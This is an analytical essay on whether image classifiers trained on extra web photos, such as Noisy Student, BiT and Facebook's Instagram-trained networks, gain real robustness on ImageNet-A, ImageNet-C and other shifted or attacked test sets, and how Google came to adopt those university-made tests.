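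They did test an L2 on ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 versions. L2 scored highest at 39.00%, followed by EfficientNet-B7 at 23.20% and ViT-B/32 at 18.52%. They list L2 at 800 pixels, although the model page they cite is for a 475-pixel version of Noisy Student. The result suggests that good framing doesn't fully explain L2's advantage, since CLIP got these images wrong under every framing tried. The evidence is weak, though, because a set built from CLIP's mistakes favours networks that make different mistakes.

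The Big Transfer paper has a more direct check for ObjectNet, in which Kolesnikov and colleagues scored their networks on whole photos and again on crops that contained only the labelled object. All the networks in this table are ResNet-152x4s.

| Network | Top-1, whole photo | Top-1, object only | Top-5, whole photo | Top-5, object only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S (ImageNet) | 36.0% | 41.6% | 57.0% | 64.4% |
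| BiT-M (ImageNet-21k) | 47.0% | 52.8% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| BiT-L (JFT) | 58.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% | 85.1% |

Cropping to the object raised every network's top-1 accuracy by 5 to 6 points, but the gap between BiT-S and BiT-L barely changed, at 22.2 points compared with 22.7 without cropping. Being better at finding the object in a cluttered scene therefore explains very little of what BiT gained from training on more photos.

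For Noisy Student, the comparison with the supervised L2 is probably sound too. Xie and colleagues give no image size for that network on ImageNet-A either, but they had no obvious reason to test the two L2s differently, and if the sizes match, size cannot directly produce the 34.1-point gap. The comparison with Facebook's network is less certain. Image size could account for anywhere from about 3 to perhaps 15 of the 22.7 points, if that network responded to larger images as ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 responded to zooming. The upper figure is probably too high, because zooming also removes distracting surroundings, which an 800-pixel image of the whole photo keeps. Google and Facebook both released their networks, so anyone with the hardware could settle the question by scoring each on ImageNet-A at several sizes.

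### Training on distortions like those in the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and a few of RandAugment's operations resemble them.

In the first version of the paper, Xie and colleagues wrote that they had not deliberately optimised for robustness, for example through data augmentation. They concluded that the gains came "without the need for deliberate data augmentation", which was hard to reconcile with a method that relies on strong augmentation. In the published version, they removed both phrases and added a footnote acknowledging a "small overlap" between their augmentations and the corruptions in ImageNet-C, which might have improved the results.

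They also added an appendix that lists the operations and the corruptions, which the table sets side by side.

| RandAugment operation | Match in ImageNet-C | Match in ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Brightness | Brightness |
| Contrast | Contrast | None |
| Sharpness | No exact match, but four corruptions are blurs | No exact match, but two perturbations are blurs |
| Rotation | None | Rotation |
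| Translation (two directions) | None | Translation |
| Shearing (two directions) | None | None |
| AutoContrast, equalize, invert, posterize, solarize, colour | None | None |
| No matching operation | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise; defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur; snow, frost and fog; elastic, pixelation and JPEG | Gaussian and shot noise; motion and zoom blur; snow; tilt; scale |

Xie and colleagues count brightness, contrast and sharpness as the main augmentations that overlap with ImageNet-C. They do not count AutoContrast or equalize, though both also change an image's contrast.

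Brightness and contrast can account for only part of the student's 14.2-point gain over the supervised L2 on 299-pixel files, because the mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally. If the supervised L2 scored its average of 42.5 on both and the student made no mistakes on either, the mCE would fall by only 5.7. The true contribution must be far smaller, because no network is perfect on those images and the supervised L2 had also trained on both distortions.

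That last point is also Xie and colleagues' main defence. Their supervised L2 was trained with RandAugment, so these operations alone cannot explain why the student did better. They add that Facebook's network was also trained with changes in brightness and contrast.

The defence covers which distortions each network was trained on, but not how many distorted photos. The student processed far more of them than the supervised L2, so augmentation may have helped it more, even though the operations were the same.

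The limit is also looser if sharpness counts as practice for blur, because six of the 15 corruptions would then overlap with RandAugment. The same extreme assumption would allow a fall of 17, more than the whole gain. Scores for each corruption would show whether the student improved as much on noise, snow and JPEG compression as on brightness and blur, but Xie and colleagues give only averages and a few selected pictures in which the student handles snow, motion blur and fog.

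The overlap is wider on ImageNet-P, where it covers three of the ten perturbations (brightness, translation and rotation). The student's flip rate was 11.5 points lower than the supervised L2's on 299-pixel files. If the supervised L2 had flipped at its average rate of 23.7 on those three perturbations and the student had never flipped on them, they would account for 7.1 of the 11.5 points, which is again an upper bound rather than an estimate.

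ImageNet-A contains no artificial distortions, so there is no direct overlap with the training augmentations to measure. Strong augmentation can still help there, though. Taesiri and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.00% on ImageNet-A, while one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 3.87% and one trained with MoEx and CutMix scored 7.97%. The gap between the two L2s is much larger, at 34.1 points, and both used RandAugment.

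### Photos in both the training and test sets

JFT-300M and ImageNet both consist of photos from the web, so some photos appear in both. Xie and colleagues removed ImageNet validation images from JFT, but they do not describe how they matched the images and refer readers to earlier Google work. Kolesnikov and colleagues went further and removed exact and near duplicates of the test images for every task on which they fine-tuned BiT. This removed fewer than 50,000 of JFT's 300 million images.

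In another experiment, they left the training photos alone and removed the near duplicates from the ImageNet validation set instead.

| Pre-training images | Validation images with a near duplicate | Accuracy on all 50,000 | Accuracy without the duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFT-300M | 6,470 | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| ImageNet-21k | 3,834 | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet | 879 | 80.3% | 81.3% |

About 13% of the validation images had a near duplicate in JFT, but removing them raised the accuracy by only 0.1 points. This implies that the JFT-trained network correctly classified about 87% of the duplicated images, about the same as the rest. The ImageNet-trained network correctly classified only about a quarter of the 879 validation images with near duplicates in its training set. This is probably because some of these images are labelled differently in the training and validation sets, so a network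 that had memorised the training label would get them wrong.

BiT-L reached 87.5% on ImageNet after training on the cleaned JFT and 87.8% after training on the full collection, so the duplicates may have added about 0.3 points.

Xie and colleagues tested on ImageNet-A, whose photos came from the web, so some of them could have been in JFT. They do not describe checking for this overlap. Kolesnikov and colleagues did not use ImageNet-A, and the risk is lower for their claim about ObjectNet, which consists of newly taken photographs.

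The BiT figures give a rough idea of how much such an overlap could matter. Suppose 13% of ImageNet-A, or about 970 photos, overlapped with JFT, the same share as for ImageNet's validation images. The supervised L2 got about half of ImageNet-A wrong. If the student had learned the right answer to every overlapping photo that the L2 missed, that would account for about 6.5 points of its 34.1-point gain, or a fifth. Against the Facebook network, which got 39% wrong, the same assumption accounts for 5 points of the 22.7-point gain. The second estimate ignores any overlap between ImageNet-A and Instagram, which would have helped Facebook's network.

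There are two reasons to expect overlap to have a smaller effect on Noisy Student. First, Xie's team kept only JFT photos that an ImageNet classifier labelled with some confidence, and such classifiers tend to fail on ImageNet-A. Second, the student was trained on its teacher's predictions for the JFT photos, not on correct labels, so an overlapping test photo could teach it the right answer only if the teacher already gave that answer some probability. By contrast, hashtags and JFT's own labels can carry information about a photo that no ImageNet-trained network has.

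The 13% rate is an assumption, since the two sets of test photos come from different years and partly different sites. Researchers outside Google cannot measure the actual rate without access to JFT. They could measure how much ImageNet-A overlaps with the public YFCC100M photos, but Xie and colleagues give no ImageNet-A scores for the students trained on them.

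## Whether the gains go beyond ordinary accuracy and carry over to other tests

Networks that do better on ordinary photos usually do better on unusual ones too. Noisy Student training raised EfficientNet-L2's ImageNet accuracy from 85.5% to 88.4%, so its ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C scores would probably have risen somewhat even if the training had no separate effect on robustness. Judging the robustness claim requires estimating how large that rise would have been.

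### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to estimate whether gains in robustness go beyond ordinary accuracy. In their example, one model scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but they regard the first as more robust because it loses only 5 points there, compared with 14 for the second.

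Their measure, effective robustness, is a model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that its standard score predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ is the baseline that turns one into a prediction of the other. To fit $\beta$, the team used only the 78 models they class as standard, which learned from ImageNet's usual training photos without any technique aimed at robustness. Their other main groups were 86 models with such a technique and 30 trained on substantially more photos. (These counts add up to 194, ten short of the total.)

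The fit uses log-odds instead of percentages. The log-odds of an accuracy $p$ is

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99%, which halves a model's errors, counts as 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 51% counts as 0.04. Plotted this way, the standard models lie close to a straight line on most of the tests. The line fits ImageNet-V2, the repeat of ImageNet's test set, almost perfectly ($r^2$ = 1.00) and ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95).

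*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports one such line, fitted to average accuracy over a group of shifted ImageNet tests, with a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. A model with 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet has log-odds of 1.77, so the line predicts log-odds of 0.76 × 1.77 − 1.49 = −0.14 on the shifted tests, or 46.5% accuracy. For a model with 88.4% on ImageNet, the line predicts 51.3%. If that model averaged 60% on the shifted tests, its effective robustness would be 8.7 points.

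A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse at the standard test, since that lowers the shifted accuracy predicted for it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces. A useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness.

### Where the models with extra photos fall

Taori and colleagues tested the final Noisy Student model, Facebook's WSL networks and five BiT-M networks, but not the supervised L2. The table shows their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, with a few other models for comparison. The last column is average accuracy over 38 corruptions, a larger set than the 15 in ImageNet-C.

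| Model | Extra photos | ImageNet top-1 | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (points) | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (L2) | JFT | 88.3% | +1.11 | – |
| WSL ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Instagram | 85.4% | +1.26 | 65.5% |
| WSL ResNeXt-101 32x8d | Instagram | 82.7% | +1.59 | 60.8% |
| BiT-M ResNet-152x4 | ImageNet-21k | 85.2% | −0.31 | 67.3% |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x3 | ImageNet-21k | 84.8% | −1.35 | 63.4% |
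| ResNet-101 | JFT | 79.2% | −0.23 | 53.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.09 | 47.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with RandAugment | None | 84.7% | +0.11 | 69.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | None | 79.3% | −0.34 | 49.7% |

Noisy Student does slightly better on ImageNet-V2 than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Its accuracy fell 7.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, while a standard model of the same accuracy would lose about 8.6. The Facebook networks beat their predicted accuracy by slightly more, but all five BiT-M networks did worse than predicted. Similarly, a data-scaling study by Djolonga and colleagues found that BiT's gains on shifted photos were mostly in line with its gains on ordinary ones.

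Extra photos did not guarantee effective robustness. The ResNet-101 trained on JFT, the collection Noisy Student also used, had none. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's photos, and on 125 to 500 of its classes. Accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. More photos of the same kind seem to raise accuracy without improving effective robustness, and only some other kinds of photo seem to improve it. The student's photos had passed through an ImageNet-trained filter, which may be why its lead on ImageNet-V2 is no larger than the Facebook networks'.

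Noisy Student stood out more on video. Two of the tests, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, consist of groups of up to 20 neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. A model gets credit for a group only if it classifies every frame correctly. The standard score here is accuracy on the central frame alone. Noisy Student's effective robustness was 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust, and it was the only model with extra data that had both high accuracy and substantial effective robustness. This fits its low flip rate on ImageNet-P. The video tests are small, with 1,109 and 2,530 images.

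### How ImageNet-A bends the line

Accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't rise in a single straight line with ordinary accuracy, because of how the dataset's makers filtered the photos. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to 0.5%, the rate for random guessing among 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each further point of ordinary accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori's team therefore fitted separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy, measuring ordinary accuracy on the same 200 classes.

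The knee is at ResNet-50's accuracy because ResNet-50 was used to filter the images. If a better network had been used, the knee would presumably be at that network's accuracy. On test sets without such filtering, models lose less accuracy at first, but later models close the gap more slowly. Taori and colleagues compare this to SWAG, a filtered test of common sense in language research. When SWAG was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. They conclude that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular generation of models.

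### The student's gain in log-odds

Noisy Student training raised L2's log-odds of a correct answer from 1.77 to 2.03 on ImageNet, a shift of 0.26, and from −0.02 to 1.64 on ImageNet-A, a shift of 1.65. The ratio of right to wrong answers grew by 29% on ImageNet and became more than five times as large on ImageNet-A.

Comparing a rise of 2.9 percentage points with one of 34.1 exaggerates the difference, because a given shift in log-odds is worth more points near 50% than near 88%. The log-odds scale corrects for this, but the correction is modest. A shift of 0.26 on ImageNet-A would have taken L2 from 49.6% to only 56.0%, far short of the actual 83.7%.

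The student's larger shift on ImageNet-A does not by itself prove effective robustness, because above the knee standard models also shift more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. The student's shift of 1.65 on ImageNet-A is 6.4 times its shift of 0.26 on ImageNet, so a slope of 6.4 for standard models would put the student on their line, with no effective robustness.

Scores from networks trained only on ImageNet give a rough estimate of the slope. Each row of the table uses a line in log-odds from one such network to the supervised L2, extended to 88.4% on ImageNet.

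| Starting network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Slope | Predicted ImageNet-A score at 88.4% | Student's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 2.2% | 6.2 | 82.7% | 1.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 6.1% | 5.5 | 80.3% | 3.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 with squeeze-and-excitation | 80.2% | 14.2% | 4.8 | 77.0% | 6.7 |

By this estimate, a standard network with the same improvement on ImageNet would gain between 27 and 33 of the 34.1 points, which leaves Noisy Student with between 1 and 7 points of effective robustness. The calculation is crude because it uses accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the matching 200, draws each line through two points, and extends the line past the accuracy of any standard model.

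Some of the errors probably understate the student's lead. If the supervised L2 received larger images than the older networks, and if image size helps on ImageNet-A, the L2's score is too high for a fair baseline. The true line would then be flatter and the student's lead greater. The ResNet-50 row is the least trustworthy, because ImageNet-A was built from photos that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and another ResNet-50 scores unusually badly on them. The student's lead on the video tests is independent evidence that its training did more than raise ordinary accuracy.

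However, nobody has shown that the linear trend between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy holds up to Noisy Student's 88.4% on ImageNet. A small change in slope would erase the model's lead over the trend, and the slope is steep because ImageNet-A was filtered to keep images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues also found that most robustness techniques they tested on ResNet-50 variants had little effect on ImageNet-A. For models trained only on ImageNet, that leaves better ordinary accuracy as the main way to raise the score.

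The evidence for effective robustness on ImageNet-A is stronger for Facebook's networks. The largest scored 11.4 points higher on that test than the supervised L2, with almost the same accuracy on ordinary photos, even though image size probably favoured L2. Instagram pre-training shifted the smaller 32x8d network by 0.19 on ImageNet and by 1.99 on ImageNet-A, more than 10 times as much. Even the steepest slope in the table predicts 26% on ImageNet-A, but the network scored 45.4%. One possible reason is that hashtags, unlike the student's pseudo labels, carry information from outside ImageNet.

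### The same calculation for ImageNet-C

On ImageNet-C the student's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 77.8% with the 299-pixel files and from 62.6% to 76.5% with the 224-pixel files, gains of 0.56 and 0.67 in log-odds. Two of the standard models tested by Taori and colleagues suggest a slope of about 2.1. A ResNet-50 got 41.6% of their corrupted images right, and an EfficientNet-B7 trained with RandAugment got 69.1%. With that slope and L2's improvement on ImageNet, the expected accuracy is 77.2% for the larger files and 74.0% for the smaller ones. The student exceeded these figures by 0.6 and 2.5 points.

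The two studies used different sets of corruptions, and Xie and colleagues ran ImageNet-C on the student before its final fine-tuning, when its ordinary accuracy was probably a little below 88.4%. Correcting for that lower accuracy would raise its lead slightly. Even so, most of the gain on ImageNet-C looks like the ordinary benefit of a more accurate network. A ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, had a larger effective robustness to corruption, 14.2 points. It correctly classified 58.3% of Taori and colleagues' corrupted images, though its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower than a plain ResNet-50's.

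BiT's result on ImageNet-C is much weaker than Noisy Student's. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) gives an mCE of 58.27 for the BiT-M ResNet-101x3, compared with 28.3 for Noisy Student and 45.7 for the largest Facebook network. This implies that BiT-M got about 54% of the corrupted images right, whereas Taori and colleagues found 63% for a network of the same name. Differences in the corruptions used may explain part of this gap, but the Facebook network's two results differ by less than 2 points, so image size or another evaluation detail may also have mattered. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* also reports that vision transformers beat BiT on ImageNet-A. It describes Noisy Student as explicitly designed to withstand the ImageNet-C corruptions, which contradicts Xie and colleagues' account.

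Noisy Student's lead in mCE may not hold on every corruption. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on gradually increasing changes such as snow or a cartoon style, also compared several architectures on three ImageNet-C corruptions. The models' ranking changed from one corruption to another, and their accuracy fell at different rates as the corruption grew stronger.

### Drawings, storefronts, clothes and blur

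Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to artificial corruption poorly predicted effective robustness on natural photos. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between the two was only 0.24 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.02 on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disputed the general conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* and built four new test sets to examine it.

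ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's collectors had asked for photos only. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Network | Ordinary photos of the same classes | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% |
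| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | 6.2% | 57.5% |
| WSL ResNeXt-101 32x8d | – | 24.2% |

Instagram pre-training cut the error of the ResNeXt-101 by more than half, but Instagram has many drawings and other artwork. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the test may not be a distribution shift for a network already trained on such pictures, and that one would have to examine the training images to find out. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k, for which they cite the Big Transfer paper, cut the error by only 1.1 points.

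Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their tests and found the same split. Facebook's Instagram-trained networks and Noisy Student L2 led, and the highest effective robustness among models with extra data was 29.1 points. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k, BiT's public collection, had effective robustness close to zero or below. The caveat about Instagram also applies to Noisy Student, since JFT's web images may include renditions.

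DeepAugment with AugMix, which uses no extra photos, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. This is good evidence that artificial distortions in training can help with a natural shift. But Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment had no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Whether a gain on ImageNet-C carries over seems to depend on the kind of shift. Distorting textures should help a network recognise a cartoon, where the texture has changed, but there is no obvious reason it would help with an unusual camera angle.

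Hendrycks and colleagues also built StreetView StoreFronts, a test made of cropped shop fronts from Google's street-level photographs. They trained networks to name the type of business from pictures taken in North America in 2019, then tested them on pictures from other years, an older camera and France. The ResNet-50's error was 27.2% on new pictures like those in training and 56.7% on French ones. The best augmentation, AugMix, reduced the French error only to 55.4%. The team could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days, so they tested only augmentation methods. Noisy Student, BiT and the WSL networks have no score on this test. The result is at most a hint that the augmentation in Noisy Student would not have helped much with a change of country.

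DeepFashion Remixed tests clothing recognition when the garment is partly hidden, unusually large or small, or seen from a different side. Pre-training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k raised its score on these pictures by 3.2 points, from 55.1 to 58.3. Its score on pictures like those in training rose by the same amount, so the gap between the two stayed at 22.5 points.

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) compared results on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs with results on 1,000 naturally blurry Flickr photos covering 100 ImageNet classes. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photos, including pre-training on more data and using larger networks. The networks also ranked in a similar order on the real and artificial blurs. For blur, which accounts for four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, the artificial test therefore seems to measure something that matters in real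 photographs. The paper has no comparable check with real snow, fog or sensor noise.

### Comparison with people

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, in a total of 85,120 trials. Five sets contained pictures changed in style, for instance into sketches or silhouettes. The other twelve contained pictures with distortions such as noise and blur at varying strengths. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patterned mask, and chose one of 16 categories. The mask limits how long the brain can process the picture, which makes the comparison with the models fairer but understates what people can do with more time.

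The models included a Noisy Student network, six BiT networks and two Facebook networks called SWSL, which are different from the WSL networks in Google's comparison. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on more photos had the largest effect on accuracy on the altered pictures, ahead of changes in architecture. Noisy Student, BiT-M and SWSL all reached accuracy that standard ImageNet-trained networks had not, and the best of the 52 models matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets.

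This is favourable evidence for Noisy Student and BiT, because the altered pictures were not filtered with a ResNet-50 and every model received 224-pixel images. However, it does not separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, because the comparison is between large networks trained on extra photos and smaller ones trained without them, and it uses human accuracy as the reference instead of a fitted baseline.

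Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether models and people fail on the same pictures. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90.5% of pictures by luck, so the team measured agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $o$ is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 95% of pictures and $e$ is 0.905, $\kappa$ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. By this measure, people's mistakes still differed clearly from the models', though more training data narrowed the difference on some of the sets. Most models made much the same mistakes, even when their training methods differed greatly. This supports the view that so many networks misclassify ImageNet-A's photos partly because networks share their mistakes.

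Orhan also found that the WSL networks rely less on shape than people do. He used 1,201 pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another and counted how often a network classified them by shape. Instagram pre-training raised this share from 25.9% to 39.1% for the ResNeXt-101 32x8d. The largest WSL network reached 42.8%, so it still relied mainly on texture when the two disagreed. People choose the shape 95.9% of the time.

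### Deliberate attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a copy of the network, changes each pixel once in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many small changes, recalculating the direction after each one and bringing any pixel that has changed too much back within a fixed limit. This limit, called the strength, is the most any pixel may change. More steps give the attacker a better chance of finding an error at the same strength.

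Xie and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on both L2 networks. Noisy Student training raised accuracy by 11 points under FGSM at strength 2, and the advantage grew at greater strengths. Under a 10-step PGD attack at strength 16, the student scored only 4.4% and the supervised L2 scored 1.1%. Xie and colleagues caution that these results are not directly comparable with earlier work, because their images were 800 pixels across and larger images can make a network easier to attack.

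Ten attack steps may also be too few. Orhan attacked the WSL networks at a strength of 0.06 times the largest pixel value, or about 15 on a scale of 255, close to the 16 in Google's test.

| Network | No attack | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WSL 32x8d | 82.2% | 34.4% | 0.1% |
| WSL 32x16d | 84.2% | 40.7% | 0.3% |
| WSL 32x32d | 85.1% | 30.6% | 0.1% |
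| WSL 32x48d | 85.4% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 trained on attacked images | 65.3% | 55.7% | 47.9% |

The WSL networks, which had not been trained to resist attacks, lost their apparent resistance when the attack went from 10 steps to 50. The damaging changes had existed all along, but 10 steps were too few to find them on every image. The ResNet-152, which had trained on attacked images and had an extra component for removing noise, lost less than 8 points between 10 and 50 steps, but its ordinary accuracy was well below that of a standard ResNet-152. Orhan also searched for images that would strongly activate individual units inside the WSL networks, and found pictures almost identical to the starting images, a known sign of vulnerability to attack. He concluded that the networks had no genuine adversarial robustness.

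Xie and colleagues ran the attack for only 10 steps, so 4.4% is an upper limit on the student's accuracy against a longer attack of the same strength.

Taori and colleagues used 100 steps but much weaker attacks. The two attacks that limit the change to each pixel allowed at most 2 on a scale of 255. Averaged over four attacks, the WSL networks scored between 24.1% and 30.1%, compared with 25.4% for the ResNeXt-101 32x8d trained only on ImageNet and 24.1% for AlexNet. The only BiT-M network with a score, a ResNet-50x1, got 12.5%, worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 at 21.2%. Image size could be part of the reason, since a ResNet-50 adapted to larger images by FixRes scored 15.3%, against 20.6% without the adaptation. A ResNet-50 trained on attacked images scored 56.3%, slightly below its 57.9% on clean photos.

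Training a network to resist attacks can make it less resistant to ordinary distortions. Orhan took the WSL networks' 10-step results as consistent with a theory that both kinds of resistance come from a single sensitivity to change. Geirhos and colleagues found evidence against that theory in five ResNet-50s trained on attacked images. The stronger this training was, the worse the networks performed under random distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by half.

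## Why company labs adopted the university tests so quickly

Google researchers were interested in ImageNet-C well before Noisy Student. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released the test in July 2018, and by January 2019 a group at Google Brain, one of the company's AI labs, was recommending it to other researchers. ImageNet-A caught on faster. It came out in July 2019, and Google claimed a record on it that November.

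### The sequence from July 2018 to December 2019

The January recommendation came from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). In June, *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) claimed the best ImageNet-C score so far. In November, the same month as Noisy Student, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) reported gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A from a training method called AdvProp. Its first author, Cihang Xie, is a different person from Qizhe Xie, who led Noisy Student. In December, *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way of processing training images that helps networks withstand unforeseen corruptions.

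| Date | Researchers | Where they worked | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Hendrycks and Dietterich | Berkeley, Oregon State | Released ImageNet-C |
| January 2019 | Ford and colleagues | Google Brain | Recommended ImageNet-C for testing defences against attacks |
| March 2019 | Hendrycks and Dietterich | Berkeley, Oregon State | Released ImageNet-P |
| June 2019 | Lopes and colleagues | Google Brain, with an intern from Berkeley | Claimed a record on ImageNet-C |
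| July 2019 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Berkeley, Washington, Chicago | Released ImageNet-A |
| July 2019, revised in August and December | Orhan | New York University | Tested Facebook's networks |
| November 2019 | Qizhe Xie and colleagues | Google, Carnegie Mellon | Claimed records on all three tests with Noisy Student |
| November 2019 | Cihang Xie and colleagues | Google, Johns Hopkins | Reported gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A with AdvProp |
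| December 2019 | Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues | DeepMind, Google | Proposed AugMix |

Every company paper in the table comes from Google or its sister company DeepMind. Facebook's scores came from a university researcher who tested the networks Facebook had released. Even within Google, not every team used these tests, and Big Transfer, published in December, used ObjectNet instead. The question is therefore the fairly narrow one of why several groups at one company, some with members in common, took up tests by the same small set of university researchers.

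### Reasons the researchers gave

Ford and colleagues had a scientific reason for recommending ImageNet-C. Many researchers were studying adversarial examples, and far fewer were studying random corruption. Ford's group argued that the two problems are closely connected. Their starting point was a linear classifier, which separates its classes with a flat boundary. The distance $d$ from a clean image to the nearest misclassified point is then

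$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of random noise added to the image, $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns that share into a number of standard deviations. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies. The nearest error is then 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 3,072 colour values each, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. A classifier that makes occasional mistakes on quite noisy pictures must therefore also make one very close to the clean picture, where an attacker can find it.

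Neural networks are not linear, but the distances the group measured in several of them were close to those given by the formula. The group concluded that anyone proposing a defence against attacks should also test it on corrupted images, and named ImageNet-C as a suitable test. They also found that corruption tests could expose false defences, which only disrupt the attacker's calculations and leave the errors in place. Orhan cited the group's theory when Facebook's networks briefly seemed to resist attacks, but later tests by Geirhos and colleagues count against it.

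Lopes and colleagues wrote that systems deployed in the real world need both high accuracy on clean images and robustness to naturally occurring corruptions, and they treated ImageNet-C as a model of those corruptions. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also justified AugMix by the data shifts that occur in deployment. Neither justification depends on Google's own products, and the Patch Gaussian experiments used only public research datasets. The task closest to practical use was object detection, in which a program finds and names the objects in a scene. On pictures with added noise, Patch Gaussian raised the detector's average precision from 11.6% to 26.1%.

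In the Noisy Student paper, Qizhe Xie and colleagues explain that the three tests count as robustness tests because their images are either much harder than ImageNet's or different from the training images. They also call the lack of robustness in vision models an important research direction. But they don't say why they chose these tests over others, such as ImageNet-V2, which was also public by then, so any explanation of the choice has to be inferred from circumstances.

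Safety was one of the test makers' motives. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted ImageNet-C to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications, and they had a grant for the work from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The safety argument is much less prominent in Google's papers, which cover accuracy, robustness and deployment.

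### Contacts between Google and the test makers

The links between the two sides are well documented, because the researchers recorded them in author lists and acknowledgements.

| Person | Connections |
|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Co-created ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and ImageNet-A; lead author of AugMix, at DeepMind; thanked by the Noisy Student team for robustness evaluation |
| Justin Gilmer (Google) | Thanked by Hendrycks and Dietterich for suggestions on ImageNet-C; co-author of the January recommendation, Patch Gaussian and AugMix |
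| Ekin Cubuk (Google) | Co-author of the same three papers; thanked by the Noisy Student team for help with RandAugment |
| Barret Zoph (Google) | Co-author of AugMix; thanked by the Noisy Student team for help with RandAugment |
| Quoc Le (Google) | Co-author of Noisy Student and AdvProp |
| Cihang Xie (Johns Hopkins, Google intern) | Lead author of AdvProp; thanked by the Noisy Student team for robustness evaluation |
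| Emin Orhan (New York University) | Tested Facebook's networks; thanked by the Noisy Student team for robustness evaluation |

Gilmer is the earliest link. By March 2019 he had commented on the ImageNet-C paper and co-written the Google paper that recommended the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich also cited an earlier paper in which he urged researchers to study attacks more realistically. So Google Brain had someone who knew the test and its makers from near the beginning, and he worked on two more of the papers in the sequence.

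Cihang Xie is probably the closest link to Noisy Student. He and Le were testing EfficientNets on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A for AdvProp, and Noisy Student's networks are also EfficientNets. The Noisy Student team could probably reuse his evaluation code, or at least ask him how to run the tests. The acknowledgement credits him only with helping with robustness evaluation, so the details are unknown.

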